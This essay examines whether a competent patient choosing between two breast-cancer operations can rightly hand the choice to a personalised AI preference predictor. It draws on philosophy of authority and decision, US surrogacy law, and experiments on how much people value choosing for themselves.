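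Raz's theory is about authorities that impose duties, such as governments. Ana's model can't impose duties on her as long as she can dismiss it, but his conditions are still a good test of whether she would be wise to follow it.

Suppose first that the model is a perfect copy of Ana's judgment. It picks the operation she would have picked, including any mistake she would have made, so following it can't get her a better operation. But she also has reasons to sleep this week, to spend the evening with her sister and to avoid a choice that frightens her, and the copy lets her have the same operation with less misery. If the surgeon needs an answer by five o'clock, a copy of the judgment she would reach after a quiet fortnight could also protect her from haste.

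A real model will sometimes pick the operation she would not have picked. Let a be the probability that it picks the same one as she would, L the loss to her from having the other one, and R the value to her of not having to choose. Delegating is worthwhile when

R > (1 − a) × L

Nobody has shown that the 75% agreement rate of the best model in Park and colleagues' study holds for surgery. If it did, a would be 0.75, and Ana would gain from delegating as long as L was less than four times R. A coin toss has an a of 0.5, so if it spared her as much distress, it would be worthwhile only if L was less than twice R. The model is therefore most useful when L is between two and four times R. If the operations would suit her almost equally well, a coin is nearly as good, and if the wrong one would be a disaster, she should decide for herself.

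A model that corrects Ana's errors could do better on the normal justification condition. If she overestimates how bad radiotherapy would be, the model might pick the operation she would choose if she knew better. But its choice would then no longer simply be the one she would make. Its role would be closer to that of an experienced nurse, and Ana would need some reason to think it as reliable as one.

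Raz holds, as Kirby quotes him, that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", by an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter. Kirby argues that this requirement conflicts with other parts of Raz's work, but that without it Raz can't claim that people under authority still rely on their own judgment. The defence of Ana's request depends on that claim. She can test a copy against her own answers, but it would choose no better than she does. A correcting model might choose better, but it is very hard to test, because when it disagrees with her, either of them might be wrong.

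Even an accurate predictor can fail the dependence condition. If a model correctly forecasts Ana's choice from what similar women choose, it hasn't weighed any of her reasons. It would come closer to meeting the condition if it worked from her diary entries about swimming and waiting rooms and showed which ones it used.

How much independence matters here depends more on how Ana sees the decision. Raz values autonomy partly because people shape what matters to them through their choices. Few people would let a model choose whom they marry, even if it chose well. Ana may see the decision about her operation as a chance to settle something about who she is, or as a hateful chore with medical consequences. Her request suggests that she sees it as a chore.

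On Raz's account, according to Kirby, consent can rarely justify an authority that fails the other tests, although it may tip the balance in marginal cases. Ana's signature would then give her little reason of its own to follow the model. But it would still permit the surgeon to follow the model, because Ana has the right to decide about her body. Similarly, if a woman lets her cousin pick the colour of her kitchen, the decorator may use that colour even if the cousin has poor taste, because the kitchen is hers to decide about. Ana can use Raz's test to judge whether she used her right wisely.

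### People who would not want a prediction

Not everyone would make Ana's request. In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz raises an objection about incapacitated patients who have wishes about how others decide their treatment. One of them is Adam, who hasn't spoken to his mother for years and wants her to have no say if he is ever unable to decide. A severe brain haemorrhage leaves him unconscious. He would not want life support, but he never told anyone. His mother guesses this correctly, while the rest of the family believes he would want it. If the hospital excludes his mother, as he wished, he stays on life support that he would have refused. If it uses a predictor that correctly identifies the treatment he would want, it respects that preference but may ignore his wishes about how the decision is made.

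Mainz sees no principled reason to put a patient's wishes about treatment above his wishes about how it is chosen, and thinks it would be worse to ignore Adam's wish about his mother than his wish about treatment. He cites a study in which roughly 15% of patients would prefer that nobody used a predictor for them. A hospital that used one by default would override those wishes. It could try to predict who is in that 15%, but the best tool for that may be the predictor itself. The hospital would then have to predict whether the patient would accept that use, and so on.

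Ana's request stops this regress, because nobody has to predict whether she wants a prediction. Mainz's argument then supports her, because if wishes about procedure matter as much as wishes about treatment, the surgeon has a strong reason to respect hers. She can also state any more specific wishes, such as keeping the diaries from her divorce out of the model.

One patient's request for a predictor does not show whether another patient wants one. Even if 85 out of 100 patients would welcome a predictor, that patient may not, and the hospital can ask her if she is competent. For unconscious patients who never said whether they wanted one, any decision procedure may go against someone's wishes, and Mainz accepts that his objection also applies to human surrogates' predictions. He suggests continuing with predictors while finding better ways to take such wishes seriously.

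Delaware lets people leave instructions in advance about how others will make their health-care decisions and whom those decision-makers should or should not consult. Adam could have excluded his mother in one sentence, and a patient who dislikes predictors could exclude them the same way.

### Whether software can be a health-care agent

McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?*, imagine a program called CareDecider. A user fills in a profile, answers some questions, and prints and signs a medical power of attorney naming the program as her proxy. In their example, a woman arrives at hospital in a coma with almost no chance of cognitive recovery. Her doctor enters the prognosis, and the program predicts with 94% confidence that she would want artificial feeding and other aggressive treatment. The prediction is based partly on her being strongly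 religious, since 97% of other strongly religious users wanted life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances. McElfresh and colleagues note that state law governs the power of attorney form.

A form appointing the predictor would probably fail in at least three states. Delaware requires an agent to be an "individual", which its act defines as an adult or an emancipated minor. The act has a separate, wider term, "person", that includes companies, so "individual" excludes both the program and the company behind it. Nebraska requires a "natural person", according to the definition reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. Florida requires a "competent adult", according to Elder Needs Law's *Florida Health Care Surrogate and Advanced Directives Statute*.

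Such wording makes sense because a Delaware agent owes the patient a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of loyalty. A court can hold a human agent accountable for breaching that duty, but if a program works against the patient's interests, the court can do little except act against the company that made it.

Even a human agent normally has no power while the patient can decide. In Delaware, the agent's power begins when a qualified examiner or a court finds that the patient lacks capacity, and it ends if the patient regains it. Utah Code's *Powers of agent and default surrogate* (2025) starts from the same rule. Under these rules, Ana's sister couldn't use a health-care power of attorney to choose between the two operations now.

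Florida is more flexible because it lets a patient give a surrogate the power to decide immediately, without any finding of incapacity. But under Florida Statutes' *Capacity of principal; procedure* (2023), the patient's wishes still control while she has capacity, and her decisions take precedence if they materially conflict with the surrogate's. Of these laws, Florida's comes closest to Ana's plan, although the surrogate is a human rather than a model.

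Ana's sister could accept that role in Florida and consult the model before deciding. The decision would then legally be the sister's, but if she approved whatever the model picked without reading it, the model would in effect be deciding. In Delaware, Ana might also instruct a future agent to follow the model, because agents must follow the directions in an advance directive. That instruction would take effect only once Ana had lost capacity, and a court might object to an agent who exercised no judgment. Earp and colleagues offer their predictor only as an aid to human decision-makers, not as something an agent must follow.

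Ana can most simply avoid the legal obstacle by reading the model's answer at home and then telling the surgeon, "I'll have the larger operation." The surgeon can treat this as her own choice, whatever led her to it. The obstacle matters only if she wants the surgeon to take the answer directly from the model. Even then, Florida doctors must explain the treatment plan to a patient with capacity before carrying it out. Ana would learn which operation the model had picked and could object, so the model's choice would stand only if she didn't, even if she had meant it to be binding.

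### Software that shops and sends email

People already let software act for them in less serious matters. Personal agents on sale in 2026 can browse the web, send email and buy things through their users' connected accounts. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts formed by "electronic agents" even when no human reviewed what the programs did. Despite the name, these agents are tools that hold no office, and a user whose program orders a kettle generally has to pay for it.

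This doesn't show that Ana's model can also do without special legal status, or that the surgeon could treat its pick as her order. Someone shopping for a kettle can say that it must cost less than £40 and arrive by Friday, check the delivery against those instructions, and return it if it doesn't match. Ana's instruction is to pick what she would choose, so nobody can check the result without asking her, and she can't undo the operation if the pick is wrong.

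An agent that handles email is a closer comparison, because it may do something its user can't easily undo, such as accepting a job offer or ending a friendship. A careful user can have it draft such messages and wait for her approval, but Ana wants to skip that step.

It can also be hard to take back control given to a commercial agent. Binker Cosen (2026) argues in *Illusions of Control* that control over consumer "digital replicas" gradually passes from the user to the platform. These replicas include systems trained on a person's emails and messages to respond as she would. Someone who deletes her replica may not know whether her records still shape the company's other models. If she wants to keep the replica but stop the company from training on her data, she may find that she has to accept both or leave. She usually can't move the replica to a competitor, and the company can change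 its prices, terms and permitted uses.

Ana can therefore revoke the model's power over her operation by telling the surgeon, but she may never get her diaries out of the company's systems. The company could also update the model after she tests it, or add a safeguard that stops it from answering medical questions. Her authorisation should name the version she tested and lapse if the company changes it.

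### If Ana disagrees with the model

Suppose the model picks the larger operation, the surgeon tells Ana the plan, and she finds that she wants the smaller one.

If the model was meant to forecast her likely choice, her choosing the smaller operation is strong evidence that its forecast was wrong. The evidence isn't conclusive, since hearing the model's answer may have changed what she wants. People who toss a coin sometimes learn from their disappointment which side they were hoping for. But the company can hardly defend the larger operation as what she would choose when she is choosing the smaller one.

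The conflict is harder to resolve if Ana asked for a model that would follow her deeper values or correct for her fear. She expected it to disagree with her, and the company may say that she is panicking, as she warned them she might. Her choice of the smaller operation should still prevail while she is competent. The model's power came from her right to decide about her own body, and she didn't lose that right by appointing the model. Florida's rule for human surrogates has the same result, and Delaware's act provides that signing a directive does not affect a capable patient's right to make decisions about her care.

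The appointment still does something for Ana even if it gives way to any objection, although a critic could say that it then isn't really an appointment. As long as she doesn't object, the plan goes ahead, and letting that happen may be much easier for her than making a plan herself. The appointment also doesn't have to give way to every sign of regret. If she says "I was rather hoping for the other one", she may be taking the decision back, or she may only be voicing a passing hope of the kind she didn't want to act on. The surgeon should ask which she means. If she still wants to leave the decision to the model, the larger operation can go ahead. If she isn't sure, the surgeon should wait for as long as the cancer safely allows.

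Ana might want a stronger commitment. Because she knows she is likely to panic, she could try to make the appointment irrevocable, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Delaware permits something like this for mental health care. A person can direct that she may not revoke her directive during a psychiatric or psychological event that she specifies in it. She must give this instruction in a separate document, and at least two adult witnesses who are physically present must attest that she understood the consequences and acted without coercion. A 2026 bill in the Hawaii State Legislature contains a similar clause.

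Such a clause might suit a woman with bipolar disorder who has been through several manic episodes and can describe how they begin. She also knows which treatment she refused each time and was later glad to have had. Ana has no earlier cancer to learn from. Her surgeon would also have no reliable way to tell panic from a change of mind, since a sensible person might be frightened of either operation. Unlike Odysseus, Ana wouldn't know what she was committing herself to, because she hasn't seen the predictor's pick. Enforcing the clause could mean removing the breast of a competent woman who was telling the surgeon to stop, and nothing she signed earlier could make that acceptable.

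Ana could bind herself more gently, for example by asking the surgeon to wait two days before switching operations at her request, and then to check that she still wants the change. Her sister could use the time to remind her why she handed the decision over. The delay should apply only to a switch from one operation to the other. If Ana says she wants no operation at all, the surgeon must stop at once, because she can still have surgery later but can't undo it.

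## Whether a predicted choice is one's own

A patient may have every right to let a model choose for her and still wonder whether the choice was her own. Comparing two patients who receive the same treatment helps isolate this question. Ana has now changed her mind about delegating. She spends a fortnight at her sister's house, talks to women who have had each operation, thinks it over on long swims, and tells the surgeon that she will have the smaller one. Bea has the same cancer, surgeon and values, but she tests a personalised predictor, appoints it in writing and lets it choose, as Ana once planned to do. Bea's predictor is flawless, meaning that it always picks what she would have picked after a fortnight like Ana's. It picks the smaller operation, and the surgeon performs it.

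No real predictor is close to flawless. But if the model is flawless and Bea validly appointed it, she didn't get the wrong operation and nobody took the decision away from her. Her treatment fits her deep commitments as well as Ana's fits hers, so she has non-alienation. She also decided who would choose and could have dismissed the model at any time, which gives her a good claim to sovereignty. If Bea still lacks something, neither of Enoch's two concerns fully captures it.

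### Finding out and making up one's mind

Bea never made up her mind about the operations. The philosophers Stuart Hampshire and Richard Moran both distinguished making up one's mind from finding out what is in it. Moran points out that "I don't know what I want" can mean two things. The speaker may have a definite desire that she is hiding from herself, which a perceptive friend could help her discover. Or she may still be weighing her options, with no desire to discover yet, and her uncertainty will end only when she forms one. She could learn about a hidden desire from a good model, but if she hasn't formed a desire, the model can only predict which one she will form.

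In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) explains the difference between predicting and deciding by the kind of reasons each uses. A player who predicts that she will lose a match relies on evidence, such as how good her opponent is. A player who decides to lose on purpose considers what she would gain, such as saving her strength for the next round. Both expect to lose, but the first has answered whether she will lose, which anyone can ask, and the second has answered whether to lose, which only she can settle. Similarly, Ana's love of swimming was a reason for her to choose the smaller operation, whereas Bea's model used Bea's love of swimming as evidence of what she would say.

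Being certain that one will do something is different from deciding to do it. In one of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists have put a chip in someone's brain and tell her that they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she is sure that she will walk, but to walk intentionally she still has to decide to, for reasons such as the sunshine.

Bea's plan is possible because a surgeon can remove a tumour while the patient is asleep, whereas nobody can go for a walk on purpose without intending to. Bea had to agree to surgery, and she did so by agreeing to whatever the model picked, but she never had to intend the smaller operation in particular. The radiotherapy is more like the walk, because for some weeks she must get up, travel to the hospital and lie still under the machine, and the model can't do any of this for her.

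A critic might still accuse Bea of avoiding a decision. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), by the philosopher Stephen White, describes a friend who has come into some money and says he will gamble it away. He agrees there are better uses for it but insists he is only making a prediction, for which he has good evidence. White thinks the friend is speculating about what he will do when he ought to be deciding. This is a version of what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith.

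Bea could make the same mistake. If she tells people that the model revealed which operation she was going to have, and that she had nothing to do with it, she is pretending that the prediction settled the matter by itself, when it had that authority only because she gave it. But if she says that she left the choice to the model, she is telling the truth and taking responsibility for the choice.

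Hieronymi argues that predicting one's own decisions is often harmless. A woman can be certain she will marry her partner, for the same reasons her best friend is certain, and then decide to marry him. The trouble starts when people predict, as the gambler does, that they will do what they think they shouldn't. Hieronymi also imagines someone who can't keep up her morning walks and pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go at 7:30 every day. One dreary morning she settles on the sofa instead, still confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes.

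Both sides can use this example, although Hieronymi is not writing about AI proxies. Bea's defenders can say that a person may arrange for her future choices to turn out as she would like, and be certain that they will, without evading anything. Critics can reply that even these scientists had to get the walker to decide. In another of Hieronymi's examples, a woman's friend predicts that she will adopt a child. She trusts the friend and believes the prediction, but she has not yet decided. Bea stays in that position permanently, because she knows what she would have decided but never decides it.

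### What deciding adds

Since Bea had the same operation as Ana, it may seem not to matter that she never decided on it. But a decision can commit the person who makes it. Sartre described a gambler who sincerely resolves to stop and discovers the next day, back at the table, that yesterday's resolution won't hold him unless he stands by it. Ana is well placed to stand by hers. When she is exhausted in the third week of radiotherapy, she can go back over the reasons that persuaded her and see whether they still do. Bea at first has only the model's word that she would have chosen this. She can largely make up for it, though, by looking at the evidence the model relied on, agreeing that the smaller operation makes sense, and resolving to see the treatment through. The commitment would then be hers, even though it came after the choice. (If neither operation was better for them, Ana's commitment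 may also have given her a new reason of the kind Chang describes.)

Making decisions also shapes people's characters. Someone who has weighed hard options, lived with the results and admitted her mistakes will probably get better at choosing. She may also learn about herself. In the second week, Ana realised that she minded the thought of losing her breast much more than she had told anyone. The model's prediction for Bea reflected the same feeling, but Bea may never have noticed it. Delegating one decision will hardly stunt Bea's character, and declining to agonise over a close call can show good judgment. Handing over every hard choice for ten years would be more worrying.

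Bea's position also differs when someone asks her to explain the choice. Hieronymi links the difference between predicting and deciding to a difference in what people are answerable for. If Ana's sister asks why she kept her breast, Ana can give the reasons that moved her, and her sister can argue with them. Bea can explain why she appointed the model, and can say that it relied on her love of swimming and her regrets about past hasty decisions, and that these would have persuaded her too. That explains how the choice came about, but Bea didn't choose the smaller operation for those reasons, because she didn't reason about the operations. Similarly, an employer who leaves hiring to a manager has to answer for the new recruit, even if she can't say what impressed the manager at the interview.

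People also can't always defend a choice by saying they would have made it anyway. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. A friend tells him something embarrassing, and Pierre repeats it at once to impress a popular crowd, reasoning that he would have let it slip sooner or later. He may be right, but that doesn't excuse him. Bea's operation wrongs nobody, so she has little to excuse. Being unable to give one's own reasons is a more serious problem when a choice affects other people.

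### Respect, will and facing death

Bioethicists have raised related objections to preference predictors, mostly with incapacitated patients in mind. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, think that a model could not fully respect a patient's autonomy even if developers solved every technical problem. A decision might be accurate by chance, so in their view respect also depends on what kind of agent makes the decision and how. They argue that autonomy requires consciousness, subjectivity and free will, and that only another autonomous agent can fully respect it.

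Starke and Jox add that a model can't take responsibility for a value judgment. Often nobody can check afterwards whether an end-of-life decision was right, so whoever made it has to live with having made it. They expect surrogates, professionals and "even patients themselves" to be tempted to escape this by handing their judgment to digital twins, whether or not the patient has lost capacity.

Earp and colleagues, who offer their predictor only as an aid, reply that hospitals should have policies to keep relatives and clinicians responsible for treatment decisions. Starke and Jox had already doubted that this would work. They argue that once a predictor has proved more accurate than surrogates, surrogates won't realistically be able to disregard it, and it will in effect decide. This is no objection in Bea's case, since she wants the model to decide.

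The argument about respect also seems weaker in Bea's case. The surgeon owes her respect and can show it by listening to her and carrying out her instructions, just as a doctor can respect a patient by following a written directive, even though the directive itself can't respect anyone. The argument about responsibility is stronger. If Bea's sister had chosen for her, the sister would have shared the burden and had to face Bea if things went badly. The model can't share that burden. Bea has avoided making the decision, but she hasn't passed the responsibility to anyone else, apart from whatever the company owes her if its product is faulty.

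Funer and Hempeler argue that even a highly accurate prediction is different from an expression of the patient's will. They rely on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who thought it wrong to treat an advance directive only as evidence of what a patient would choose. Signing a directive is performative, meaning that it is itself an act, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. For Buchanan and Brock, a competent patient's informed consent is likewise "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". In a related conference abstract, *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making*, Funer and Hempeler conclude that a prediction can reconstruct how probable a choice was but cannot make the patient its author.

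The comparison between predictions and directives concerns patients who have lost capacity. Bea's case involves both a prediction and an act of will, because the model forecast her choice but she appointed the model herself. Ana signed for the smaller operation, while Bea signed for whichever one the model picked. Bea's instruction was less specific, but every patient leaves some things open. Ana, for example, let the surgeon decide exactly where to cut and how to close the wound. Bea left open the question that mattered most to both of them, which is an important difference, but it looks like one of degree.

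Daus (2025) makes an argument in *Personalised patient preference predictors, being-towards-death, and human autonomy* that applies directly to competent people. Drawing on Kierkegaard and Heidegger, Daus starts from the facts that everyone will die, that death can come at any time, and that it ends all the projects and relationships that give a life meaning. Nobody can do another person's dying for her. Someone who faces these facts can better judge which of her projects and relationships deserve her time. Writing an advance directive encourages her to face them, because she has to consider, for example, which activities she would have to lose before she wanted treatment to stop.

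Earp and colleagues suggested that a predictor could ease the psychological burden of writing a directive. Daus worries that it would do so by reducing the task to ticking a box on a consent form. The person might then miss the chance to bring her life into line with her values, which would be a loss of integrity as well as of a useful exercise. Relatives who let the predictor decide for a patient might miss a similar chance to reflect on their own lives. In a later talk, Daus (2026) argues that anxiety about death frees people by helping them see that no single picture of themselves has to define them, and that a language model that removed the anxiety would also remove this freedom.

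This is a good reason to hesitate before letting a model write one's directive. But the argument depends on how people write directives, and someone can fill in the form at a solicitor's office in ten minutes without much thought. She may do her serious thinking about death after a funeral instead. The argument is also weaker in Bea's case, because her diagnosis has surely made her think about dying already. The surgeon expects similar survival with either operation, so choosing between them would probably have taught her little about facing death.

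### Governing oneself without deliberating

People do many things without deliberating first. A woman takes the same train every morning, and her bank sends money each month to a charity she picked years ago. When she is driving, she turns down wine without weighing the pleasure against the risk. Her husband has booked their holidays for twenty years because he knows what she enjoys. She still runs her own life, since people would rarely govern themselves if doing so required fresh deliberation every time.

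Bea's defenders can say that she governs herself in the same way. She exercised judgment when she delegated, because she compared the model's answers with her own and concluded that this choice wasn't worth spending a fortnight on. The repeat prescriptions that Earp and colleagues mention in their reply to Annoni are a similar case.

The holidays are closer to Bea's case than the rule about wine is. The woman who refuses a glass is applying a rule she set herself, whereas Bea decided only who would choose for her. The wife doesn't pick the holiday destination either. She finds out in March that they are going to Portugal, and she is pleased.

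A bolder defence is to question why it should matter whether the choosing happens inside Bea's head. Both women's values led to the smaller operation, Ana's through a process in her brain and Bea's through one in a computer. Even Bloom and Paul, who discuss why people dislike impersonal ways of deciding, accept that the contrast between personal and impersonal decisions may at some level be an illusion. Our own decisions also have causes, which may turn out to be algorithms. But Ana ended up intending to have the smaller operation, while the computer produced only a forecast of what Bea would intend. Somebody still had to turn that forecast into a decision, and Bea did so in advance, without knowing which operation she was deciding on.

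It may also matter that the husband who books the holidays is a person. Um (2022), in *Autonomy, shared agency and prediction*, argues that a patient who designates a surrogate makes her responsible for the matter and trusts her to take good care of it. Others often see such a surrogate simply as the person most likely to know what the patient would prefer, and a predictor might predict this better. But Um thinks that following the designated surrogate's decision respects the patient's autonomy in a way that following a predictor can't, and explains this by shared agency. Um also argues that trying to predict someone's hypothetical choice can disrespect her autonomy.

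Um's argument is about incapacitated patients, but it can be extended to competent ones. Bea's defenders can use it to show that following someone else's decision can still respect a person's autonomy, so the fact that Bea didn't choose the operation can't count decisively against her. But the argument also suggests why a husband's choice may belong to his wife in a way that a model's does not. If the hotel in Portugal is awful, the couple can say "we chose this", and he will probably feel that he owes her a better one next year. Bea can't share a choice with her model like this, because the model can't accept responsibility or feel that it has let her down.

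Bea might answer that she wanted her own choice, not a partner in the decision, and that another person always brings wishes of his own, such as a husband's fondness for golf resorts. The charge of disrespect hardly applies to her either, since she asked for the prediction. Discussing incapacitated patients, Moore and colleagues ask whether it matters morally that people wrestle together with what a patient would want, whatever answer they reach. Ana and her sister did something like this over a fortnight of dinners. Bea's model made such conversations unnecessary, though she could have had them anyway.

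So Bea seems to lack something, but less than her critics suggest. The choice is hers roughly as a house is hers if her agent bought it on her instructions. She authorised it and has to answer for it but, unlike Ana, she didn't reach it by her own thinking.

### The economist's job offer

Bloom and Paul begin their discussion of uncomfortable decisions with a joke. A behavioural economist has a job offer from a more prestigious university that pays better but is in a less attractive city, farther from her ageing parents. As she agonises over it, a friend points out that she teaches decision-making for a living and says she should list the pros and cons, give each a weight and add them up. She yells at him that this is serious.

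Bloom and Paul doubt that distrust of such methods explains this reluctance, because people happily consult hotel ratings and survival statistics. The economist may well find a list useful, but she doesn't want it to decide for her. They suggest that people want both autonomy and authenticity in an important decision. By autonomy they mean making the decision oneself, on any grounds at all. Someone can autonomously pick a hotel because its name reminds her of her honeymoon. In their sense of authenticity, someone decides authentically if she imagines what each option would be like to live with and knowingly chooses the one that is true to herself. This differs from non-alienation, which other authors also call authenticity. Bea's treatment, for example, fits her commitments perfectly, although she never imagined living with either operation.

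In a later version of the story, the economist hires a benevolent AI, which works out which job people like her have enjoyed most, picks it, and turns down the other. Bloom and Paul say that her decision is neither autonomous nor authentic, even though she hired the AI herself. If she buys only the figures and does the sums herself, they consider the decision autonomous but still not authentic. By these definitions, Bea's decision is neither, although her model predicts what she would choose, while the economist's AI looks for the job that will make the economist happiest. But the definitions already exclude handing the process over to an algorithm, so failing to meet them doesn't show that Bea lost anything by doing so.

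Bloom and Paul agree that the person should make the final choice, but disagree about whether she must also imagine the lives she is choosing between. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable with the AI's assessment as long as they had the last word. People want meaning and purpose as well as happiness, but he thinks an impersonal process could estimate these too. Paul thinks that the scores leave out what each life would be like, and that a new job partly changes who the economist is, so the economist would need to imagine herself in both jobs before choosing.

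Paul's requirement is hard to meet, even for Ana. Paul argues that nobody can fully imagine certain lives in advance, such as life as a parent. Ana has never lived with the after-effects of either operation. If she has to imagine them accurately, she may not have chosen authentically either, and her case differs less from Bea's. The future selves in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* might help her imagine each option, though not reliably, since they described only good outcomes. Bea could also talk to them and then leave the choice to her model, in which case she would have done the imagining Paul asks for without making the final choice.

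Bloom and Paul describe what people are comfortable with, and how much control people want is an empirical question. Discomfort doesn't prove that a person has lost anything worth having. They give the example of a website that chooses books for a user, who knows that its choices make her happier and teach her more than her own. They admit that it might be perverse of her to insist on choosing for herself.

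### Lunch, treatment, a vote and a proposal

How much someone loses by letting a flawless model choose for her depends on why the choice matters. Sometimes she mainly wants the result, and choosing is just her way of getting it. Other times it matters, to her or to other people, that she makes the choice herself.

Ordering lunch is an easy choice to delegate. Some people let a partner or even a waiter choose their dishes, as Bloom and Paul note, although many like to approve the recommendation. If the model orders the dumplings Bea would have ordered, she gets the same meal and misses only a few minutes of reading the menu.

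The operation is far more serious, but it too matters mostly because of how it affects Bea's body and how she spends the next few years. How much she minds not having made the decision herself depends on her. A patient who feels that cancer has taken away all her control may badly want to make this choice, while Bea saw it as one more chore. Having chosen isn't always a comfort, either, since Ana may blame herself if the cancer comes back in the breast she kept.

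Some treatment decisions lose more than others when a model makes them. Suppose Chris, the Christian Scientist in Schwan's example, is awake and competent and needs a transfusion. If a model correctly predicts that Chris would refuse and the doctors withhold the blood, the treatment is consistent with Chris's faith. But refusing the blood in person, and perhaps dying as a result, is itself an act of faith that Chris would not have performed.

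A vote loses even more when a model casts it. One ballot almost never changes the result of an election, so people who vote usually care about more than the difference their own ballot makes. If a flawless model voted for each citizen, the same party would win, but no citizen would have had to ask herself whether the government deserved another term. The models would even have to predict how people would respond to arguments that nobody had bothered to make. Votes also affect other people, who can fairly ask for reasons. A man whose local hospital is closing won't be satisfied if his neighbour says that her model predicted she would vote for the party closing it.

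Many people vote out of habit or copy a friend who follows politics more closely, and their votes count like anyone else's. But they mark the ballot themselves and know which party they are voting for. Britain lets some voters appoint a proxy, but the voter normally tells the proxy which candidate to choose, whereas Bea's model would have to choose the candidate itself.

A marriage proposal loses almost all of its significance when a predictor makes it. Bloom and Paul imagine a suitor who proposes by telling his beloved the exact estimated values of being married and not being married, and announcing that being married scores higher. It is a terrible proposal, but he has decided to make it. Now suppose that his model correctly predicts that he would propose this evening and sends the proposal from his account while he is at the gym. The wording is exactly what he would have written, but he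 still hasn't asked her to marry him. A proposal offers a commitment, and nobody can commit to something just by being predictable. As Hieronymi's examples show, he could be completely certain that he was going to marry her and still have to decide to.

Appointing the model beforehand would hardly help the suitor at the gym, because the woman would then learn that he had let software decide whether he wanted to marry her. People sometimes marry by proxy, as when a stand-in says the vows for a soldier overseas, but the soldier has already chosen whom to marry. The suitor can still put things right by calling the woman and asking her himself.

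## What people want from a proxy

Bea was content to let a model decide about her operation, while Ana eventually concluded that she would rather choose for herself. A patient who would hate to give up a decision has a good reason to keep it, even if a model would decide just as well. Economists have measured how common this feeling is by letting people pay to keep a choice or to give one up. Bioethicists have mostly asked what people would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

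### Paying to keep a choice

Most people would rather pick their own lunch. They know what they like, so they expect to pick a better one than someone else would. Their preference therefore doesn't show that they value choosing for its own sake. To find out whether they do, researchers have to remove this expected advantage, or measure it and subtract it.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value making a decision apart from the outcomes it brings. They paired up participants and gave one member of each pair the right to run a project, which she could keep or hand to her partner. Whoever held the right chose the project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely but cost more. The first participant had to state the lowest effort from her partner that would persuade her to hand over the right.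 At that level, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her, and each amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later, the participants put a price on the same gambles with no decision right attached. On average, they valued the gamble they got by delegating about 17% more than the one they got by keeping control, which means they had demanded a better gamble as compensation for giving up the decision.

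A participant who kept control also decided what happened to her partner, so she may have enjoyed the power. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) compared three possible motives in experiments in France and Japan: power, independence from others, and self-reliance. People in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. This counts slightly against AI proxies, because someone who wants to rely on herself would have to give that up with any proxy, while someone who only dislikes having another person decide for her might be happy with software.

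In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured how much money people would give up to keep control. Each participant looked briefly at questions from her own quiz and from a partner's, and estimated how likely each of them was to get each question right. She then chose several times whether a $20 prize should depend on her own answer to one question or her partner's answer to another. If participants had cared only about the money, they would always have backed the answer they rated more likely to be correct, and so bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of her expected earnings to keep control.

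Without the estimates, participants' overconfidence would have looked like a preference for control. In their 2012 working paper, Owens and colleagues report that control mattered mostly when participants thought the answers were about equally likely to be right. When they thought one answer was more than 20 percentage points likelier to be right, they nearly always backed it. Many participants paid nothing for control, more than a quarter paid something, and a few paid to avoid it.

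These participants kept control over whose performance earned the prize, which is different from choosing between two things one might want. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, came closer to Ana's situation. They had 1,422 people make ten choices between gambles online, then used each person's answers to construct two gambles she should value equally, so that choosing between them couldn't get her a better one. Each person then stated, through a series of offers, how much she would pay to choose between the two herself instead of letting someone else choose for her. She could also pay to avoid choosing.

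Of the participants, 53.8% would pay to choose, 27.1% would pay not to, and 19.1% would pay for neither. Those who wanted to choose offered 14% of the gamble's expected value on average, and those who didn't offered 9%.

The result gives a rough measure of R, the value to a person of not having to choose. Delegating is worthwhile only if R exceeds her expected loss from a wrong pick. When two gambles are equally good, neither pick is wrong, so the proxy's accuracy doesn't matter and she should delegate whenever R is positive. R was positive for about a quarter of the participants and negative for about half. Those with a negative R would have been worse off delegating even to a flawless predictor.

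Freundt and colleagues also ran a version in which the alternative to choosing was a coin toss. The average amount people would pay to keep the choice fell by half, although 46.7% would still pay something. People may therefore dislike delegating partly because another person decides for them. The experiment doesn't show whether people would treat a predictor more like a person or more like a coin toss.

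People are also more willing to delegate a choice when they are less sure what they would choose. *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?* (Dykstra, Exley and Niederle, 2022) found this in a large experiment, apparently because delegating let people avoid deciding. This is a problem for anyone selling preference predictors, because the customers most eager to delegate may have no settled preference to predict.

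The participants in the gamble and quiz experiments were competent adults deciding for themselves in the present, with money at stake. But the sums were small and the consequences were brief. Someone who would pay a little to choose between two gambles might pay a lot to avoid choosing between two operations, or might refuse to give up that choice for any amount of money.

### Handing the choice to software

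*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) compared human and AI delegates in two paid laboratory experiments, one about hiring and one about forecasting. Participants stated how willing they were to hand decisions to each delegate. They used both too little, even after learning that the delegates performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that much of the apparent aversion to algorithms may be a reluctance to let anyone else decide. That fits the coin-toss result, although a forecast can turn out right or wrong in a way that Ana's choice between two operations can't.

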